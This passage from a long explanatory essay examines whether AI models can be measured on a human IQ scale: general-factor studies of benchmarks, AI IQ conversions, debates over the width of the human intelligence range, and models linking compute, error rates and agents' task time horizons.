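These are the steps of principal component analysis, the simplest version of the method. Factor analysis proper mainly differs by setting aside the variation unique to each benchmark. If *k* benchmarks all correlate with each other at *r*, the first component accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k* of the variation. For five benchmarks, that is 20 percent (one benchmark's worth) if they are uncorrelated and 60 percent if the correlation is 0.5. In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation in test scores.

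The figures for AI models are higher. In 2023, David Ilić found that one factor accounted for 85 percent of the variation among 1,232 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Ilić and Gilles Gignac later found 66 percent for 591 models, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

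*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* itself reports 90 percent, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. Those five didn't include MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. MMLU-Pro's correlation with HumanEval, a programming benchmark, was only 0.04, so including it might well have lowered the figure.

A single factor also leaves some patterns unexplained. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a general factor but had to add separate links between particular benchmarks. Models that did better than expected on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, tended to do worse than expected on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Burnell and colleagues (2023), cited in the same paper, needed three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

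A common objection to the largest study is that many of its 1,232 models are variants of one another. Anyone can take a base model, train it a little further and submit the result to the leaderboard. If all the entries came from 40 base models, the study would have closer to 40 independent observations than 1,232. A few strong base models with dozens of variants each could then make every pair of benchmarks look strongly related. The 75 percent from 156 distinct models suggests that a large factor would remain without the variants, though probably one smaller than 85 percent.

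Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor in language models' benchmark scores mostly reflects the models' size rather than a general ability. Among children aged 4 to 16, vocabulary, running speed and shoe size all correlate because all three increase with age. Similarly, language models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) do better at nearly everything, so their scores correlate across benchmarks. When Kearns included size in his statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared. The new model also fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and it predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than an existing method that extracts a language model's capabilities from its other benchmark scores and leaves out its size.

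In Ilić's own data, the correlation between model size and *g* was 0.48, so size accounted for about 23 percent of the differences in *g* (0.48 squared). The rest could come from better data or training methods. The common cause may not matter much for a chart of progress, as long as it raises most abilities together, but it matters more when deciding whether to call the factor intelligence.

A general factor in AI requires only that models which are better at one thing tend to be better at others. GPT-4's improvement across many different exams at once fits that well. Some sceptics reject the idea because abilities have arrived in an odd order. Computers beat the best humans at chess long before they could hold a conversation, and chatbots that wrote decent essays couldn't count the letters in a word. But a general factor doesn't require abilities to arrive in any particular order.

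A strong general factor is compatible with very uneven abilities. Suppose three models get 60, 70 and 80 percent on a law exam, and 5, 10 and 15 percent on a test of reading clocks. The scores correlate perfectly, so one number is enough to rank the models on both tests, but all three are still terrible at reading clocks. Factor analysis can't show this because it rescales the scores on each test, which removes the difference between the average law score and the average clock score.

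Real models have uneven profiles like this. In the study of 18 models, GPT-4 answered 79 percent of the verbal questions correctly but only 53 percent of the numerical ones, and no model got above 20 percent on puzzles with a missing number. A critic quoted by VentureBeat in May 2026 pointed out that GPT-5.5 had reached the ceiling of MMLU-Pro but failed half the time on ClockBench, a test of reading clock faces.

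A single model's IQ score can depend on its settings. Bing Chat had three modes, which ran on the same model with different hidden instructions. Petrova reports that the creative mode scored highest, with an IQ of up to 132, followed by the precise mode and then the balanced mode.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to stay uneven, with a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities and errors that few humans would make. They call this "strange intelligence". They understand general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Measuring that ability with one number requires listing the goals and environments and deciding how much each one counts. They argue that every such list is arbitrary, and that for any weighting there is another, about as plausible, that gives a very different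 result.

They accept that people who are good at IQ puzzles may also be good at other things. But that link would be a fact about humans, so in their view a high IQ score is no evidence that an AI system has broad abilities. They also think a silly mistake doesn't prove that it lacks them.

The studies of the general factor partly answer Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point. If results on the tasks people give to models go up and down together, most reasonable weightings will produce similar rankings, even if none is uniquely correct. The point is harder to answer for tasks that no benchmark covers, because nobody has calculated how results on those tasks correlate.

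### Turning benchmark results into IQ points

AI IQ has to convert benchmark results into IQs, a step Tracking AI doesn't need. Ideally, one would give each benchmark to a large sample of people and see how many do better than the model. That wouldn't work for a benchmark like FrontierMath, where nearly everybody would score zero. Shea uses hand-drawn curves in place of the missing human data. One critic quoted by VentureBeat complained that the site never fully explains how he made the curves or checked that they were right.

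Converting test scores to IQs can go wrong even for people, for whom there is real data. Astral Codex Ten's *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs* discusses a group whose average IQ came out at 124 when converted from scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test. Proper cognitive tests put it at about 110. Roughly half the gap arose because people who remembered their SAT scores had higher IQs than the rest. AI companies also choose which benchmark results to publish, and they have a reason to prefer flattering ones.

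AI IQ penalises missing results, which makes selective reporting less tempting. It also sets low ceilings on easy or probably contaminated benchmarks so that they can't lift a model above 100, which is a sensible precaution. But a model with perfect results on such a benchmark may have an ability far above 100 or may have memorised the answers, and the ceiling gives it the same score in either case.

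The site makes a similar adjustment to its separate emotional intelligence score. Claude, an Anthropic model, grades one of the two tests behind that score, so Shea subtracts 200 points from the scores of Anthropic's models on that test before converting them. Some correction is reasonable, but a different number would have given a different ranking.

Humanity's Last Exam, one of the benchmarks in AI IQ's academic dimension, is biased against the models used to screen its questions. Its makers tried every question on leading AI models and rejected those that a model could already answer (University of Sydney, 2026). When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent and o1 scored 8 percent. A new model of the same ability would probably have scored higher, because it would have known the answers to some questions that the older ones happened to get wrong. Part of the early rise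 on this benchmark may therefore come from how its makers chose the questions. AI IQ's curve may correct for this, but outsiders can't check.

Other conversions are no more reliable. *Mapping IQ, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE* uses formulas to link IQ to several benchmarks, but its first formula for Humanity's Last Exam was based on only ten data points after outliers were excluded.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that a model's results follow an S-shaped curve, from no better than guessing on benchmarks that are far too hard for it to nearly perfect on those that are far too easy. Epoch AI then uses results from around 40 benchmarks to estimate each model's capability together with each benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model that wasn't tested on some benchmarks needs no penalty, because its capability can be estimated from its other results, though with less certainty.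 But the resulting scale compares models only with one another, and AI IQ's charts are so popular because they compare models with people.

### What a rough scale is good for

Defenders of AI IQ can accept many of these criticisms. *AI Benchmarking Site Maps LLMs on a Human IQ Scale* quotes the site's description of the IQ scale as "an intuitive frame of reference, not a claim of equivalence". VentureBeat quotes users who find the charts easier to follow than another giant table and think the scores match their experience. VentureBeat itself concludes that comparing dozens of separate benchmark tables would be worse.

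The general factor gives this defence some statistical support. If every pair of benchmarks correlated at 0.7, the average of six benchmarks would correlate at 0.93 with the average of six others. Shea could then have chosen other benchmarks, or weighted them differently, and still got much the same ranking of his 50-odd models.

However, such correlations depend on the sample including both weak and strong models. Height and weight correlate well among schoolchildren of all ages, but much less among children whose heights are all within a centimetre of each other. The four models just behind GPT-5.5 on AI IQ are within about three points of each other, and a different choice of benchmarks could easily change their order.

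Measurement error makes close rankings even less reliable. CryptoSlate noted in 2025 that Tracking AI didn't publish margins of error. In April 2026, CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported a score of 150, while Ekonomim's table gave the model's best version 145. An IQ of 150 is about three times as rare as one of 145, so the five-point difference makes the model look far more exceptional.

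Large score gaps are much safer to interpret than small ones. o3 is clearly a stronger puzzle-solver than GPT-4o, because it scored 41 points higher on the public test and 52 points higher on the private one. But these scores don't show that o3 could do the job of a person with an IQ of 136, or even 116, which would have to be tested on the job itself.

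## How wide the human range of intelligence is

Psychologists design IQ tests to spread people out, so human differences fill a whole IQ chart. A chart with room for mice, chimpanzees and machines far beyond any person might show all of humanity as a thin band. An AI that took decades to reach the band could then pass through it very quickly. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a forum discussion, explains that the width of the band determines how long people will have between AI that can affect the economy and AI that can threaten human survival.

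### The village idiot and Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work full-time on AI risk, argued in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that the human range of intelligence is a thin band. His drawing puts a mouse, a chimp, the "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end of a line that continues to the right, whereas in everyday life, he wrote, intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. He put those two side by side because, he argued, their brains have the same parts and Einstein had at most minor genetic improvements. When Yudkowsky showed this drawing at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

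In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the range of human intelligence with the gap between humans and a superintelligence, a system that vastly exceeds humans in virtually all areas. According to *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), Bostrom thought the village idiot was probably closer to Einstein than Einstein would be to such a system.

The blogger Tim Urban brought the idea to a much wider audience with *The AI Revolution* (2015), which drew intelligence as a staircase. In a passage quoted in Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016), he says a machine only two steps above humans would be as far beyond us as we are beyond chimps. *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (Kottke, 2015) quotes a scenario of Urban's in which an AI takes decades to understand the world as well as a four-year-old, produces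 a grand theory of physics within the next hour, and 90 minutes later is "170,000 times more intelligent than a human". Neither that figure nor the IQ of 12,952 that Urban also mentions has a clear meaning.

In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, Muehlhauser (2015) agreed with much of Urban's account but noted that only a minority of thinkers in the field expected such a quick step from human level to superintelligence. He added that learning sometimes requires waiting for a slow natural process to finish, however fast the computer is.

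### What the argument assumes

The argument for a quick crossing has three premises:

1. Mice, people and machines all have a place on one scale of intelligence.
2. The human part of that scale is short compared with the part below it.
3. AI moves along the scale at a steady or rising speed.

If the village idiot is at 90 on this scale and Einstein is at 92, an AI that took 60 years to get from 0 to 90 would reach 92 in another 16 months at the same speed.

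Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the first premise. They say that forecasts of an exponential "intelligence explosion" sometimes depend on it too, because intelligence can't grow exponentially if minds have no single order. A commenter in the forum discussion thought one number was fairly useful for people only because human brains vary little and people's abilities correlate. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, sees intelligence as a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, with "no one place to improve it". Hanson's view looks less convincing now that language models have improved at so many tasks together.

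Yudkowsky's evidence for the second premise is that human brains are alike. But AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that similar designs can perform very differently. The fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners, though their bodies are nearly identical. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

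AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, explains differences in human intelligence partly by the harmful mutations that appear in every generation. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve. So the village idiot and Einstein may be similar in brain design but far apart in performance, and we can't tell from either gap how much work engineers would need to get from one to the other.

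For the third premise, Bostrom suggested that an AI at human level could improve quickly by reading the internet or by using much more hardware. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics* (2014) asked why developers wouldn't have used both before reaching human level. This was a good prediction, because companies trained language models on a large part of the internet, with enormous amounts of hardware, well before the models could do most of what an educated adult can.

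### How long machines took

AI Impacts has also measured how long machines took to cross the human range in particular tasks. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates the first attempt at a draughts program to 1951. Programs reached beginner level in about 1956 and superhuman level in 1994. The table gives the same two stages for other tasks.

| Task | First attempt to human beginner | Across the human range |
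|---|---|---|
| English draughts | about 4 years, less than 10 | about 38 years |
| Chess | | about 50 years |
| Go | up to 19 years | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft | | about 20 years, to high professional level |
| ImageNet (naming what is in a picture) | more than 14 years | 3 years, from untrained to trained human |

According to the older AI Impacts page, AI took about 40 years to go from a chess Elo rating of 1300, well above a beginner's 800, to the world champion's 2800.

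Draughts programs were within the human range for nearly nine-tenths of the time between the first program and superhuman play. If distance on Yudkowsky's drawing stands for time, that share should have been small. Image recognition fits the drawing much better. According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020), computers took over 14 years to match an untrained person and three more to match a trained one, so they were within the human range for less than a fifth of that time.

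Most of the slow cases are board games, which may be unusual. The starting dates can also be hard to establish. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project inspired by AI Impacts' question, found that researchers had tested some programs only against experts.

AI can take decades to cross the human range and still cover the last part quickly. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) puts AI at beginner level before 1987 and at superhuman level in 2017. In September 2015 no program had yet beaten a professional in an even game, but in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

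### Alexander's explanations

Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, and used Go to support it, before he saw AI Impacts' broader data. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), he looked for a way to reconcile the argument with the data.

He began with AI Impacts' point about mutations, which he thought left too much unexplained. Mutations can account for differences between people, but the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems far greater than the gap between that person and Einstein.

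Another possibility is that brains are badly suited to chess. Alexander imagines a girl with a powerful gaming computer that her parents have locked to run only Minecraft. She builds a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, and it does only a couple of operations per second, however fast the computer is. People may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, and the best players may be those who can apply more of their brain's real power to it. The worst human players would then be close to the worst possible, which would make the human range in chess very wide. But driving uses abilities that brains evolved for, and it seemed to Alexander in 2017 that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst and the best human drivers.

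Or perhaps machines are superhuman at some parts of a task and subhuman at others. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than any person but copes badly with ice, so its average performance falls within the human range. Alexander found it odd that the average falls there so often. One of his readers had a good answer: people compare humans with computers only on tasks where either might win, which excludes tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

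He thought the best explanation of the data was that the human range really is wide. He imagines a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that reached chimp level in five years would need another 45 years to reach Einstein at the same speed, and would spend more than 37 of those years between the village idiot and Einstein.

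Alexander looked for a real measure of this kind and found the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimp is larger than the step from chimp to human as a ratio (5 times against 3) but smaller as a difference (2 points against 5). He didn't know which comparison to use, and whether humans are far from chimps or fairly near them depends on it.

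A wide human range would be only partly reassuring. Alexander argues that if evolution produced such large gains in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design works, just as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to make bigger.

### Language models since 2023

Language models have crossed much of the human range faster than the game programs did. AI IQ's frontier rose from 75 to 136 in 31 months. At that pace, models would take just under four years to go from 55 to 145, a range that includes all but about 1 person in 370. Draughts programs needed about ten times as long to cross the human range in their game. Urban's imaginary AI went from a four-year-old's level to superintelligence in two and a half hours.

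In 2025 a Twitter user wrote that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that the drawing had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". But he pointed out that crossing it had taken less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He added that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024.

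Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research welcomed Yudkowsky's admission, because he had long considered the drawing the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being wrong about how AI would develop. Others asked him what evidence he meant. They had understood the 2008 essay as a claim about how much room there is above Einstein, which no existing model has tested. Shlegeris conceded that he had sloppily treated a claim about distance as a claim about how long, hard or expensive it would be to cross. But Yudkowsky replied that Shlegeris had interpreted his admission correctly. Yudkowsky said he had misjudged how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", but still believed there was vast space above Einstein.

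Some defenders of the drawing think a few years is short enough to vindicate it, but that seems too generous to the forecasts people made at the time. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky expected capability to rise fast at some point, over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. However, he had in mind a single AI pulling far ahead of everything else, probably by improving itself, and AI Impacts accepts that past crossing times would be weaker evidence about such a process.

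Language models may have improved more slowly once they reached roughly human ability, and a popular explanation is that they learn by imitating human writing. The internet has a vast amount of text by ordinary people, so training can take a model from random numbers to roughly ordinary human ability within months. Text that would teach it to think like Einstein is scarce, and each further advance needs new research. Critics reply that the measured trends show no clear slowdown after the early models.

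Another explanation, similar to Alexander's point about uneven abilities, is that language models know far more than any person, which can make up for weaker reasoning. A model may therefore seem about as capable as an average human while having a different mix of abilities. Some people even doubt that any current model has reached the village idiot's level in the sense that matters, because in many jobs it couldn't yet replace even a poor worker. If they are right, the fast crossing of the human range may still be ahead, and the past few years are no evidence against it.

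### The range in effective compute

Other participants in these debates measure the human range by the resources needed to cross it. A rough calculation from 2026 puts it at about two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute:

1. The effective compute used to train leading models grows about tenfold a year.
2. Models typically go from solving 10 percent of a benchmark to solving 90 percent in about a year, and so over about one order of magnitude.
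3. On an IQ test, people's chance of answering a typical question correctly goes from 10 to 90 percent over about 50 IQ points.
4. If the two curves correspond, one order of magnitude is worth about 50 IQ points.
5. Three standard deviations either side of the average is 90 points, so the human range covers 90 ÷ 50 = 1.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 63.

Human intelligence varies surprisingly widely, far more than adult height or weight. More efficient thinking or better learning would have to explain most of this variation, because brains don't differ nearly enough in size or energy use for raw computing power to explain it.

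The fourth step is the weakest, because nobody has given the same fresh questions to people and to a series of models and compared the curves. Benchmarks also mix easy and hard questions on purpose, which stretches out the climb from 10 to 90 percent. The climb on a single question would probably take less than one order of magnitude, which would make the human range narrower than the calculation suggests. The calculation's margin is 25 to 100 points per order of magnitude, which gives a human range between a factor of 8 and about 4,000. Redwood Research's rule of thumb, 15 points for every tenfold increase, gives a factor of a million.

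AI can cross even a wide range quickly if it improves fast enough. If the human range spans 1.8 orders of magnitude of effective compute, AI crosses it in less than two years when effective compute grows tenfold a year, but takes 12 years when computing power doubles every two years and nothing else improves. The contrast between draughts and language models may therefore come partly from how fast developers added resources. At AI IQ's pace, the crossing takes just under four years, which works out to about 24 points per order of magnitude. That is slower than the central estimate and just outside the calculation's margin.

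The time AI has spent in the human range isn't enough to show whether Yudkowsky or Alexander was right about how wide that range is. If Alexander's zoological IQ were right and AI improved at a constant speed, three-quarters of the time it took to reach Einstein's level would be spent between the village idiot's level and Einstein's. Draughts programs did spend most of their time in the human range, but by Yudkowsky's count, the time language models have spent there is less than 7 percent of AI's history. However, computing power grew far faster in those few years than in the decades before, so AI could easily have covered much more than 7 percent of the distance in that time.

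There is better evidence that AI can keep improving beyond the level of the best humans, at least in single tasks. Go programs were still improving three years after they became superhuman, and image classifiers five years after they matched trained people. Draughts programs continued to improve for 13 years, until researchers solved the game in 2007 and no program could do any better against a perfect opponent.

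## Why a steady rise in score can mean an accelerating rise in capability

The top score on AI IQ has risen steadily, by about 2 points a month, but many people who work on AI think the effects are accelerating. They argue that companies multiply the resources behind their models every year, and that each multiplication adds a similar number of points to the score. A model with a higher score makes fewer mistakes per step, so it can finish much longer tasks, which are worth far more than short ones.

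Stretching the scale can make any rising line appear to accelerate, so the argument has to use quantities with their own units: computation, steps, hours of human work and money.

### From resources to score

Sam Altman gave the simplest version of the first link in *Three Observations* (2025), a short essay on the economics of AI. A model's intelligence, he wrote, "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". The resources he had in mind were mainly computation and data. If *S* is the score and *R* the resources,

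S = a + b log₁₀ R

Here *b* is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in resources. If resources grow tenfold every year, the score rises in a straight line, by *b* points a year. Estimates of *b* for IQ-style scores range from Redwood Research's 15 points to the 50 points in the rough calculation of the human range.

The evidence for a logarithmic relationship comes mostly from benchmarks. As developers add compute, a model's success rate on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, which is roughly symmetrical when plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale and lopsided otherwise. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found this shape, and adds that the Epoch Capabilities Index also correlates strongly with the logarithm of compute.

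They explain the logarithm with scaling laws, which relate a model's training compute to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text:

L = A C^(−α)

*L* is the part of the loss that better training could remove, *C* is effective compute, and *A* and *α* are constants that researchers fit to data. On benchmark questions with long answers, the error rate is roughly proportional to *L*. With a widely used estimate of *α*, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. Cutting it to a tenth, which would raise a model's accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent, takes about 3 million times as much.

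A steady rise in score is expensive to maintain, and it slows if growth in the inputs slows. Data could run short, for example, because the standard recipe needs about three times as much of it for every tenfold increase in compute. Fogelson and colleagues note that companies can keep multiplying their spending only if revenue grows fast enough to pay for it, which it has so far.

By itself, this link describes diminishing returns, though it is sometimes presented as evidence that AI capability is exponential. A company that spends ten times as much each year for the same number of extra points gets less for its money each time. The logarithm would also dampen the effect of faster growth in the inputs. If AI systems sped up research so much that effective compute grew a hundredfold a year instead of tenfold, the score would rise only twice as fast.

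### From fewer mistakes to longer tasks

Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is *pⁿ*. The length at which the model still has a 50 percent chance is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

| Success per step | Steps at a 50 percent chance of finishing | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
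|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |

Raising accuracy on single steps from 99 to 99.9 percent adds less than one point to the score, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times longer. When accuracy rises steadily, the length of these tasks therefore grows at an accelerating rate. If accuracy rises by two points a year, from 90 to 98 percent, the length goes from 6.6 steps to 8.3, 11, 17 and 34.

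Capability can accelerate even while accuracy rises more and more slowly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the accuracy a model needs for its task length to keep doubling. Starting from 50 percent, accuracy must rise to 71, 84, 92, 96 and then 98 percent, so the gain needed per doubling shrinks from 21 points to 2. On a benchmark of short questions, progress could seem to have nearly stopped while the longest task a model could finish was still doubling at a steady rate.

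Sinha and colleagues also tested whether real models behave this way. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models had the plan and all the facts they needed, so they could fail only by making mistakes in carrying it out. Nearly all got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of still being right after 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 percent per step, its chance would not have fallen below 50 percent until turn 69.

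The steps were not independent. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later, and making the models larger didn't fix this. Models trained to reason before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes. When models had to do all the steps in a single turn, GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. If their steps were independent, GPT-5's error rate per step would be about a fifth of Claude's.

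### The half-life model

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's data. METR measures tasks in human minutes, so he didn't have to decide what counts as a step. If an AI agent is equally likely to fail in each of those minutes, its success rate decays like a radioactive substance, and its 50 percent time horizon is its half-life. With a half-life *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

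P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that can do a day's work half the time would complete two days' work only 25 percent of the time. A user who needs higher reliability has to assign shorter tasks. An agent with a one-hour half-life would succeed 80 percent of the time on 19-minute tasks, 90 percent on 9-minute tasks, and 99 percent only on tasks of less than a minute.

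Ord presented the constant failure rate as a first approximation for one set of tasks, and it was too optimistic about short tasks. It predicts that the 80 percent horizon is about 3 times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found that it was 4 to 6 times shorter.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted the data with a curve that allows the failure rate to change during a task:

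P(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

The constant *λ* sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton estimated *k* at around 0.6 for the AI models and 0.37 for humans.

Very reliable performance is hard to predict. For an agent with a ten-hour 50 percent horizon, the 99 percent horizon is about 9 minutes if *k* is 1 and about half a minute if *k* is 0.6. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times longer. Ord concluded that these horizons are "deeply uncertain", yet much useful work needs 99 percent reliability.

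The value of *k* also determines how much a model gains from making fewer mistakes. Halving the failure rate throughout a task multiplies the 50 percent horizon by 2^(1/k), which is 2 if *k* is 1, about 3.2 if *k* is 0.6, and about 1.4 if *k* is 2.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates at different task lengths can't determine *k*. Suppose half the tasks of each length are easy and half are hard, and every task has a constant failure rate. Almost all successes on the longest tasks come from the easy half, so the failure rate seems to fall with length even though it doesn't fall within any task. Hamilton's 0.6 is therefore only a lower limit for the true *k*.

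Running a model on the same task several times gives better evidence. Requiring it to succeed on four runs out of four is like quadrupling its failure rate, so if that rate is constant throughout a task, the horizon should become four times shorter. In an analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites, it became only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Under Zhao's model, halving the failure rate therefore lengthens the horizon by a factor of about 1.5. This estimate assumes that repeated runs are independent and that task difficulty varies in the same way at every length, and Zhao warns that the data can't confirm such assumptions. The result could also arise because human time is a loose measure of difficulty, rather than because agents become more likely to fail as they go on.

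### The hardest step

Repeated runs also agree more often than they would if mistakes were independent. Zhao reports that in 83 percent of cases, a model either passed a task every time or failed it every time, compared with about 60 percent expected under independence. So models often seem to fail because something in the task is beyond them, rather than because they were unlucky on one of many easy steps.

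*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a forum post that responds to Ord, builds a model from this idea. A long task has more steps, so it is more likely to include a very hard one, and the hardest step decides the result. In the post's version, the task draws *n*_T random numbers, the model draws *n*_M, and whoever has the highest number wins. The model's chance of success is

P = n_M / (n_M + n_T)

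If *n*_T is proportional to the task's length, doubling *n*_M doubles the time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is then exactly a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, which is at the edge of METR's range and closer to its results than Ord's original prediction was. But this model has its own flaw, since agents can also fail on steps that aren't the hardest. Ord replied that a more natural model would have the agent face all the steps in turn, with a different chance of failure at each.

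The two models give very different forecasts when combined with assumptions about compute. In Ord's original model, doubling the horizon requires halving the failure rate. If that takes 90 times the compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, each doubling takes about two years. The hardest-step post cites the board game Hex, where a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of its games, as would be expected if *n*_M were proportional to compute. If *n*_M were also proportional to compute on METR's tasks, the horizon would double every 3.6 months.

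METR first estimated that agents' time horizons double every seven months. If Ord's model is right, the scaling laws for predicting text can't explain growth this fast, so agents must have improved in some other way too. METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake. Ord's model doesn't include this ability.

### From test score to time horizon

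The percentage of METR's tasks that models complete has risen roughly in a straight line, with a steeper slope since about 2024, while their time horizons have grown exponentially. Lewis plotted the two measures against each other and found that each rise of 6 percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. A rise of 24 points, which would look like ordinary progress on most benchmarks, therefore corresponds to a time horizon about 16 times as long.

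The relation between score and task length follows largely from how the test works. A simple test might have 16 tasks that take a human 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on, up to about 18 hours. Each time a model solves the next task in the series, its score rises by 6.25 points and the length of the longest task it can do doubles. METR's method estimates a success curve for each model, but its tasks are also spread fairly evenly across the doublings in length. METR's formula uses the logarithm of the time horizon, and the number of tasks a model solves nearly determines that logarithm.

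This doesn't make the exponential a trick. METR timed the humans separately, and models might have failed the long tasks however many short ones they solved. But Lewis offers another explanation for the exponential, which has to do with people. He suggests that the time a human needs grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task relative to the person's ability:

time ≈ 10^(difficulty − ability)

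An adult who knows the times tables can answer a multiplication question instantly, while a child who hasn't learned them has to work it out. The same adult might need weeks with a textbook to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could do in an hour. Few people would conclude that the student is hundreds of times better at maths. If Lewis is right, a model's time horizon will rise exponentially even when its ability rises in a straight line, because harder tasks take people disproportionately longer.

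Decent evidence supports the human side of this. Psychologists usually find that response times vary by multiples rather than by fixed amounts, and they often use a model much like Lewis's formula. METR's own engineers were also about ten times faster than the people it hired when both did the same tasks from METR's codebase, so a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a particular group of people.

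*BRIDGE* (2026), which predicts human completion times from AI results, also treats difficulty as proportional to the logarithm of human time. It gets this relation by assuming that a model's position on the difficulty scale rises linearly over time and combining that assumption with METR's exponential trend, so it isn't independent proof of which scale measures ability.

A task's difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly even with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost in a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30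 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### One upgrade against all earlier progress

Lewis's sharpest objection is to treating the horizon itself as the amount of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50 percent horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has a horizon of 719 minutes. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. If each minute of horizon were the same amount of capability, this one upgrade would have been a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

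Part of this may be measurement error, because METR's estimates are very uncertain for horizons that long. At the 80 percent success rate, the same upgrade was only about 40 percent as large as all earlier progress. But Lewis also finds that the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was larger than all earlier progress at both success rates, and that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

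A defender of time horizons can reply that an increase is larger than the whole previous total whenever a quantity more than doubles. If a company trains a model with three times the compute of its last one, the increase is larger than all the compute used for the last one, and there is nothing absurd about that. The objection does succeed against the claim that a minute of horizon is a fixed amount of capability, but not against the more modest claim that the length of tasks models can do is growing exponentially. On the raw score, at Lewis's rate of 6 points per doubling, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be worth about 8 points, which is a good upgrade but not a historic one.

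### From ability to value

The last step in the argument is that value is convex in ability, meaning each extra unit of ability is worth more than the one before. Altman makes a very strong form of this claim in *Three Observations*, where he writes that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

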